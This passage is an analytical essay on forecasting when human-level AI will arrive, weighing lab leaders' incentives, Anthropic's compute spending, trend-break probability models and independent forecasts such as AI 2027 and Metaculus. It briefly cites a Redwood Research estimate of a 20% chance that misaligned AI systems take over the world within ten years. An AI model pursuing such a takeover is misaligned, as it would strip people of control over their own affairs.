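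Labs also have internal test results. Every time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks that staff gave it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged the results.

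Until Anthropic published these numbers in June, they gave its leaders good reasons for confidence that outsiders didn't have. But public tests already showed fast progress in software, and because the numbers come from software work, they gave the leaders little extra insight into other kinds of work.

Inside access can also mislead. An Anthropic employee claimed at a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, and Redwood Research later concluded that this was false. If staff can be wrong about something their own company can count, we shouldn't assume they are right about vaguer matters. Their workplace is also unusually well suited to AI, because their colleagues build the tools and want to use them. Someone judging from that office alone could easily expect other workplaces to adopt AI sooner than they will.

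The best argument for trusting Amodei is that he believed in scaling early. He told the Council that he and his colleagues measured the trends when a model cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and predicted that the trends would continue when one cost $1 billion. They published scaling laws for language models in early 2020, so this isn't only his recollection. The trends have since held as training costs rose roughly a hundred-thousandfold, which gave a lucky guess many chances to fail.

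However, he told Patel that in 2019 he put the chance of reaching powerful AI at only about 50%. His early belief is also better evidence that scaling will keep working than that it will produce human-level AI by a particular year.

### Selection and incentives

Lab leaders would probably expect AGI soon whatever the evidence was, because people who don't expect it rarely found companies to build it. Suppose 1,000 researchers make honest guesses, and 50 of them expect AGI within ten years. If those 50 start all the labs, every lab leader will expect AGI that soon, even though 95% of researchers disagree. The broad agreement among Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk is much weaker evidence than agreement among four people picked at random.

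Amodei believed in something like AGI long before he had evidence from large language models. In 2007 he told a friend that the Singularity would arrive by 2040, according to a *New York Times* report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. Selection may well explain why someone with that belief now runs an AI lab, but not why his date is now about twelve years earlier. He attributes the change to what he has seen of scaling.

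Selection can also make successful founders seem better at forecasting than they are. If 20 equally confident founders each back a different approach with a one-in-20 chance of working, on average one succeeds, and we hear much less about the other 19. This is a reason to discount the early bet on scaling somewhat, but the discount should be smaller because the prediction held up in so many later tests.

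The leaders also gain when people believe their forecasts. Investors will pay more for a company that may soon sell genius-level work, and Amodei made his promise about ending major diseases in a video for prospective Anthropic shareholders. Short timelines also help with hiring. The Standard's October 2026 profile, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, reports that admirers credit him with attracting the world's best researchers to "history-changing projects", which would be harder if the change were 40 years away.

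Forecasts can influence policy too. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic used its expectation of powerful AI to argue for 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027, tighter controls on chip exports and far wider use of AI in federal offices. Anthropic would benefit from all three, but it also asked the government to get better at testing powerful models, including Anthropic's own, so its requests weren't purely self-serving.

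Redwood Research's critic takes AI seriously, and puts the chance that misaligned systems literally take over the world within ten years at about 20%. But he advises against trusting Amodei's offhand remarks much, especially when Amodei has a reason to exaggerate. He prefers precise claims in Anthropic's official technical documents because they have more safeguards against falsehoods. Anthropic's statements in March 2025 support this advice, since the formal submission was worded more carefully than the announcement.

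A simple sales motive doesn't easily explain the leaders' warnings. On CBS News, Amodei called for a slowdown only two months before Anthropic's stock market listing. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that the company was urging an industry-wide pause while it prepared to go public. Anthropic's position was more guarded than Fortune's account. The company wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and expected to join one if other leading labs verifiably did the same.

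Sceptics answer that warnings can be good marketing. A company that says its product could threaten humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. A large company can also afford to follow safety rules that might ruin a small rival. The Standard reports that some people see Amodei as a skilled operator who exploits fear of technology to serve Anthropic's interests. An offer to pause if everyone else does also requires nothing of the company making it until everyone else accepts.

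Delays that cost money are harder to dismiss. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for about six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and so may have given up the chance to lead the market. That decision and the training delay of late 2026 are fair evidence that he means what he says about danger, but he could still be wrong about the date. Somebody who fears AI also has a reason to stress early dates, because a warning that comes too late does more harm than one that comes too early.

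### What the leaders do with their money

Patel thought Anthropic was spending too cautiously for its forecasts. He argued that if a country of geniuses was one to three years away, its work would be worth trillions of dollars, so the company should want the biggest data centre it could get. He told Amodei that this caution "seems rational if you have more moderate timelines".

Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Because data centres have long lead times, the company already had to order its compute for the end of 2027. Matching the trend would mean committing to $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or about $5 trillion in total. The table shows how far revenue would fall short of the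 first year's bill if it grew more slowly.

| Growth in revenue | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but one year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

A lab could sensibly refuse this bet even if it thought fast growth more likely than not. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example in which $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue, with half the compute serving customers and half going to research. At that ratio, a lab that plans for $1 trillion of revenue needs $667 billion of compute and makes a profit of $333 billion if the revenue arrives. If revenue is only $100 billion, it loses $567 billion. A lab that plans for $100 billion of revenue makes a profit of about $33 billion in either case.

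If p is the probability of fast growth, the large order has the higher expected profit only when

333p − 567(1 − p) > 33

which requires p to be above two-thirds. And this assumes the lab could survive a loss of $567 billion. Since it couldn't, it should want to be almost certain before placing the large order. It might resell some of the compute, but not for much if demand was weak across the industry. Anthropic's caution is therefore consistent with Amodei's even odds on one to three years. It fits less well with the flat statement that powerful AI "will emerge" by early 2027.

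Patel reasonably replied that a country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for cautious customers, because it could start its own companies or work on better AI. Amodei doubted that $1 trillion of compute a year would bring substantially more than $300 billion, and Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. A lab could be its own first customer, but it would have to pay for the data centre while its geniuses did the research, and the research would bring in no money until somebody bought the result.

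Amodei's other defence is that revenue may lag behind the technology. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive one or two years after the "country of geniuses", and could stretch this to five, though he was sceptical that it would take that long. This makes his position consistent but harder to test, because small orders could reflect doubts about the technology or only about how fast customers will adopt it.

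Anthropic was making a larger bet than Amazon relative to its size, though its spending looks cautious in dollar terms. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compares the company's plan to spend $50 billion on US infrastructure with planned capital spending in 2026 alone of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta. Anthropic's $50 billion was five times its annual revenue at the time, while Amazon's $200 billion was less than a third of its own.

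Share sales are weak evidence of whether insiders believe the forecasts. Of the 825 million shares in Anthropic's planned offering, existing shareholders were to sell under 24 million, or less than 3%, according to Financial Express. People who secretly expected a stall would want to sell more, but companies and their banks usually limit how much insiders can sell at a listing.

The data-centre orders are good evidence that the labs expect demand to keep growing quickly for a year or two, but not that they expect AGI soon, because a very good coding assistant could create that demand alone. A leader who expects AGI in 2028 but slow adoption could order the same amount of compute as one who expects AGI in 2035 and booming sales of coding tools until then.

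## How should a forecaster combine the trend with the risk of a stall?

A modest risk of a stall makes very late dates more likely, but it may not move a forecast's median. If the trend puts human-level AI three years away, the median stays at three years unless the trend has more than about a one-in-five chance of breaking each year. Even a much lower yearly chance of a break can leave a substantial chance of waiting ten years or more. Allowing for uncertainty about exactly where the trend leads, and whether it will speed up, makes early dates more likely as well as late ones.

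### Amodei's own combination

Amodei told Patel there was a 90% chance of powerful AI within ten years. He assigned 5% to shocks such as a war over Taiwan and 5% to work that nobody can verify. Adding the two risks is accurate enough, because if they were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%.

But this split only explains why powerful AI might take more than ten years. He gave even odds that it would arrive in one to three years, which leaves a 40% chance that it arrives between the third year and the tenth, and he didn't break down that 40%. Most of the stalls that forecasters worry about would delay arrival into that period, including a two-year blockade, slower growth in compute, and a missing idea that takes four years to find.

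The 50% and the 90% happen to fit a very simple forecast. Suppose powerful AI has the same chance q of arriving in every year, if it hasn't arrived before. An even chance within three years requires

(1 − q)^3 = 0.5

which gives q = 20.6%. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after ten years is then 0.794^10, or 9.9%, almost exactly the 10% Amodei left over. The match is probably luck. He was speaking off the cuff, and when he gave the 50/50 hunch he put the ten-year chance at 95–99%, not 90%. With 99%, an AI that hadn't arrived after three years would need about a 43% chance of arriving in each of the next seven.

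Someone who trusts a trend shouldn't forecast a constant yearly chance, because the trend gets closer to its target every year. A constant chance suits events like the decay of a radioactive atom, which is equally likely in the next year however long the atom has already lasted. The table compares the constant chance with an invented forecast that also gives 50% within three years and 90% within ten, but puts more probability near the trend's date.

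| Arrival in | Constant yearly chance | Centred on the trend's date |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 21% | 5% |
| Year 2 | 16% | 15% |
| Year 3 | 13% | 30% |
| Year 4 | 10% | 20% |
| Year 5 | 8% | 10% |
| Years 6–10 | 22% | 10% |
| Later or never | 10% | 10% |

The two forecasts give very different odds after a missed date. If human-level AI hasn't arrived after three years, the constant forecast still gives a 20.6% chance that it arrives in the fourth, while the second forecast gives 40%, because AI is probably just a little late. After five years without arrival, the constant forecast gives 69% for the next five years and the second only 50%, because by then something has probably gone wrong with the trend. Amodei sounds more like the second forecaster, since he told Patel he had "pretty strong confidence that it won't be off by much". That is hard to reconcile with the constant forecast, in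 which the first year is the most likely.

### What a yearly risk of breaking does to the date

The model below is an illustration, and its inputs are round numbers, not measurements. Suppose the trend line reaches human level in T years, and each year it has a probability h of breaking if it hasn't broken before. The chance that AI arrives on time is

(1 − h)^T

With T = 3 and h = 15%, this is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61%.

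The outcome in the other 39% depends on the kind of break. Suppose half the breaks are slowdowns that halve the growth rate, as Whitfill and colleagues expect if compute growth halves, and the other half are permanent plateaus. A slowdown at worst doubles the whole wait, so human-level AI still arrives within six years in half of the broken cases. Adding these cases to the 61% gives a total of about 81%, and the remaining 19% are plateaus.

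| Yearly break rate | 3-year line: on time | 3-year line: within 6 years | 10-year line: on time | 10-year line: within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 93% | 60% | 80% |
| 10% | 73% | 86% | 35% | 67% |
| 15% | 61% | 81% | 20% | 60% |
| 20.6% | 50% | 75% | 10% | 55% |
| 30% | 34% | 67% | 3% | 51% |

The median moves past the line's date only when the chance of arriving on time falls below one half. That takes a yearly break rate above 20.6% for a three-year line, but only above 6.7% for a ten-year line. The 20.6% figure also appeared in Amodei's forecast, where it was a yearly chance of success rather than of trouble, because the two figures come from the same equation. If two people both put the risk of a stall at 10% a year, the one who thinks human level is three years away would be right to keep the line's date as her median, while the one who thinks it is ten years away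 should move his median almost six years later.

The break rate matters most when it is near the threshold, as it may be for the recent fast pace. Gott's rule, which predicts how long a trend will last from its age, gave a seven-year-old trend a break rate of 10–12.5% a year. But it gave the fast pace that began around 2024 only a 40% chance of lasting three more years, or a break rate of about 26% a year. With that rate and a three-year line, the median moves to about four years and four months. A forecaster's choice between the seven-year trend and the recent pace matters more than the details of the model.

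Assuming that plateaus never end is too pessimistic, since somebody may find the missing idea. In the 15% case, about half of the plateaus would have to end in time to raise the ten-year total from 81% to Amodei's 90%. Assuming a single break, however, is too optimistic, because a slowdown could turn into a plateau.

### Adding uncertainty about the trend, and a chance of acceleration

The model so far treats T as known, but forecasters disagree about both the doubling time and the task length that would count as human level. Suppose the horizon grows from Astra's 40 hours in September 2026. If it doubles every four months, it reaches a work-year in mid-2028 and a forty-year career in the first half of 2030. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches a work-year at the end of 2029 and a forty-year career in early 2033. Measured from the start of 2027, T is about a year and a half in the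 earliest case, about three years in the middle two, and six years in the latest.

Even the current horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, rather than the factor of about four expected earlier. It also estimates that horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies are a half to a third as long as on METR's. At four months per doubling, the easily checked tasks are 17 months ahead of METR's trend and the companies' tasks are four to six months behind it. The real lag may be longer, since the rough fit to OpenAI's data gave a horizon for the company's own research one-eighteenth as long as Astra's, which puts that work about 17 months behind.

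Progress could also speed up. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress would be if tests showed AI systems beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The median expert said 20.5% and the median superforecaster 18%. They thought beating people at day-long research tasks would be much weaker evidence, since many already expected AI to do that by 2027.

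Some acceleration seems to have happened without that condition. In November 2026, METR reported a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. A forecast that allowed for stalls but not for acceleration would have underestimated progress this year.

Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 gives the three-year line a weight of 50% and the 1.5-year and six-year lines 25% each. She keeps the 15% break rate. She also assigns a 25% chance to the growth rate doubling from now on, which would halve the time each line takes. The four-month doubling time already includes the acceleration of 2026, so that chance must cover only further acceleration.

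| Human-level AI by the end of | One 3-year line, with breaks | Three possible lines, with breaks | The same, with a 1-in-4 chance of doubled growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 2028 | 0% | 20% | 31% |
| 2029 | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| 2032 | 81% | 72% | 76% |
| 2036 | 81% | 76% | 79% |

All three forecasts have a median at the end of 2029, but they differ in how much probability they put on earlier and later dates. A forecaster who uses a single line rules out 2028. One who allows for uncertainty about the target and the doubling time gives 2028 a real chance, and also sees roughly a one-in-five chance that human-level AI still won't exist at the end of 2036. The probabilities jump at a few dates because the model has so few lines, and a finer set of lines would smooth them.

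If half of the plateaus ended in time, the last figure would rise from 79% to 88%, close to Amodei's 90% for ten years. His short-range forecast of about even odds by early 2029 is harder to reproduce, because the model's probability for that date is little more than 31%. To match it, the forecaster would have to put more weight on a work-year being enough, or on further acceleration.

### Mistakes in combining the risks

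A fitted trend already reflects the ordinary setbacks of the years it covers. Labs had failed training runs, delayed chips and disappointing models between 2019 and 2026, and the horizon still doubled at the measured rate. Suppose such problems delay progress by two months a year. A forecaster who subtracts those two months from the trend counts them twice, which stretches the doubling time from 4 months to 4.8 and moves a work-year horizon from July 2028 to about December. Her break rate should include only problems that were absent from those years or much smaller in them, such as a war over Taiwan, a year-long pause, or the end of compute's exponential growth.

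A forecaster who treats linked risks as independent will overestimate the chance of some delay and underestimate the chance of a long one. For example, a loss of investment and a failure of methods might each have a 20% chance of happening and each cause a three-year delay. If they are independent, there is a 64% chance of no delay and a 4% chance of a six-year delay. But investors are likely to leave if models stop improving. If either event makes the other 50% likely, the chance of no delay rises to 70% and the chance of a six-year delay rises to 10%.

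Some links between fast progress and a stall make early dates less likely. OpenAI paused training in 2026 because its models had become dangerous, and a government would have the strongest reason to impose a long pause if AI were improving very fast. A forecaster who applies the same chance of a pause to every scenario will overestimate the chance of human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, because the scenarios in which it arrives that early are the most likely to provoke a pause.

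People also often quote a conditional forecast without its condition. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing. It gives a 15% chance that such a system could already replace the best human AI researchers. Otherwise, it estimates that reaching that level would take people working without AI about four years. It also estimates that AI would make progress on algorithms five times as fast, which shortens the four years to about ten months and gives a date of early 2028. Someone who gives the starting assumption a 20% chance, and the rest of the forecast a 50% chance if that assumption holds, gets only a 10% chance that events follow this path by then.

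A forecaster's most likely year can come well before her median, because delays could push the arrival of human-level AI back by many years, but it can't arrive before today. In the constant forecast fitted to Amodei's numbers, the most likely single year is the first, the median is at three years and the average wait is more than four. *AI 2027*, a detailed story about superhuman AI, led many readers to confuse the most likely year with the median. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Lifland, one of the co-authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The team wanted a detailed story and accepted that any particular one was unlikely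 to come true.

### How independent forecasters handle slowdowns

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. This second milestone requires AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, so it is at least as demanding as Amodei's powerful AI.

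Their forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If someone gives such a slowdown a 25% chance and thinks it would delay the second milestone past 2027, the middle of the forecast's range falls from 50% to about 38%. The assumption excludes only deliberate slowdowns, so the forecast should still account for wars, shortages and plateaus. In a reply to a reader about an earlier version of its model, the AI Futures Project explains that compute and the number of human researchers grow more slowly in later years. If AI hasn't arrived by then, each further step takes longer, which spreads the late part of the forecast over many years.

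The November update relies mainly on METR's report. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI, and Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. When they extrapolated the recent improvement in models' research judgment, they got July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that AI performs at Anthropic gave late 2027, and extrapolating what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. These estimates are less independent than they look, because they use data from much the same recent months and rely partly on one company's figures.

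Lifland and colleagues also ran their full model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI's speed-up had reached 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those histories was February 2027. But three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. Either the measurement or the model may therefore be wrong, and if the model is wrong, histories selected from it aren't a reliable guide. If the true acceleration were 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.24 times, which would have surprised far fewer people. Lifland and colleagues examine why their model failed but say they could not reach strong conclusions.

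Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to reach their estimate, but one sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the published report, with its redactions, "is missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to know by exactly how much. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he already believed in the acceleration before the report appeared. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down.

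The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved later and then earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's median for that milestone was about 2030 before METR's report and 2027 afterwards. A forecast that moves three years because of one report must have been based on little evidence, and the next report could move it back.

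The first model had a serious technical flaw. It gave roughly 40% weight to a curve on which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time. A computational physicist who read the code pointed out that those times add up to

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

no matter how many doublings there are. On this curve the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. When another reader put 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The model also treated the 10% as certain, so it understated how much the result depended on a guess.

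AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) reported wide uncertainty. Lifland's time-horizon model put a superhuman coder in 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. A revision one month later gave 2029, with an interval from 2026 to 2052. The forecasters also published an overall judgment that took geopolitics and the economy into account. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

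*AI 2027*'s accuracy so far is hard to judge. Second Thoughts, a website that examined the project's own scoring, reports that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the prediction, and revenue was at 80%. The project replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that reversal must be real progress, but such a large swing in a short time mainly shows that nobody can measure the speed-up well.

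Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, treats slowdowns differently. Its forecasters predict when a system will meet four conditions, so they have to allow for wars, pauses and anything else that could delay it. In February 2026 the forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. These figures imply that in each year between those dates, AGI would have about a 10% chance of arriving if it hadn't already, half the constant annual chance that fits Amodei's numbers. But nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from stalls, because Metaculus publishes only the combined result.

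The Metaculus definition also makes the comparison difficult. It requires general robotic skills, so its date could fall after the arrival of what Amodei calls powerful AI. Yet it doesn't require a system to work alone for long periods or have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The median forecast has also been unstable. In 2020 it was 50 years away, and it then fell steeply. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the median date moved later by about two years.

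Older forecasts by outsiders gave much later dates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 33 superforecasters gave AGI, on the Metaculus definition, a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with more interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. In a survey that same year, thousands of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that can do every task better or more cheaply than people, but they were told to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. Reports often quote that median as if it were unconditional.

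These groups have mostly erred in the opposite direction from the lab leaders. In 2022 the researchers expected AI to write simple Python code only around 2027, but models could do it by 2024 at the latest. The superforecasters of 2022 made predictions about training compute that have already failed. We can't conclude from this who is right about AGI itself, because every AGI forecast that could prove too late is still open. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It also notes that rewording the same survey question can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, which is more than the gap between Amodei's forecast and Metaculus's.

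### Which date should a planner use?

A planner often shouldn't use the median at all, because being late and being early rarely cost the same. Suppose somebody has to choose a date by which to be ready. Each year of being late costs L, and each year of being ready too soon costs E. Let F be the probability that AI arrives before the chosen date. Moving the date back by a year saves E if AI hasn't arrived and costs L if it has, so it pays to keep moving it back until

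F = E / (E + L)

If preparing too early and preparing too late are equally bad, the planner should use the median date in the forecast. If preparing too late is nine times as bad, the planner should use the 10th percentile.

A government team might have to protect power stations from AI-run cyberattacks more capable than any human's. A year without protection could be disastrous, while finishing a year early would mostly waste some money. If being late is nine times as bad as being early by the same amount, the team should be ready by the 10th percentile of its forecast. In the last column of the illustrative forecast, that date falls in 2028, more than a year before the median, and the team should meet it even if it thinks human-level AI in 2028 is unlikely.

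A medical charity might need to plan for the late end of the forecast instead. It funds ordinary research on a disease, and powerful AI may make that research unnecessary. If the money runs out a year before AI arrives, patients lose a year of progress, which the charity might count as four times worse than paying for a year of needless research. If so, it should keep enough money to last until the 80th percentile of the arrival date. In the illustrative forecast, that date is later than the end of 2036, even though AI probably arrives by the end of 2029. A lab deciding how much compute to order faces a similar problem, since it can go bankrupt if revenue comes a year late.

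A higher break rate can therefore change a planner's decision even if the median stays the same. In the three-year model, raising the rate from 5% to 15% doesn't change the median, but it raises the chance of a plateau from 7% to 19%. The charity would need a much larger reserve, while the cyber team's date would hardly change.

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They also suggest deciding in advance which events should force a change of plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Claude's share of the work at Anthropic was already rising fast in 2026, so the second event could happen in 2027. Zvi would reject any plan that needs more time than that or has no fallback if 2027 passes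 without a superhuman AI researcher.
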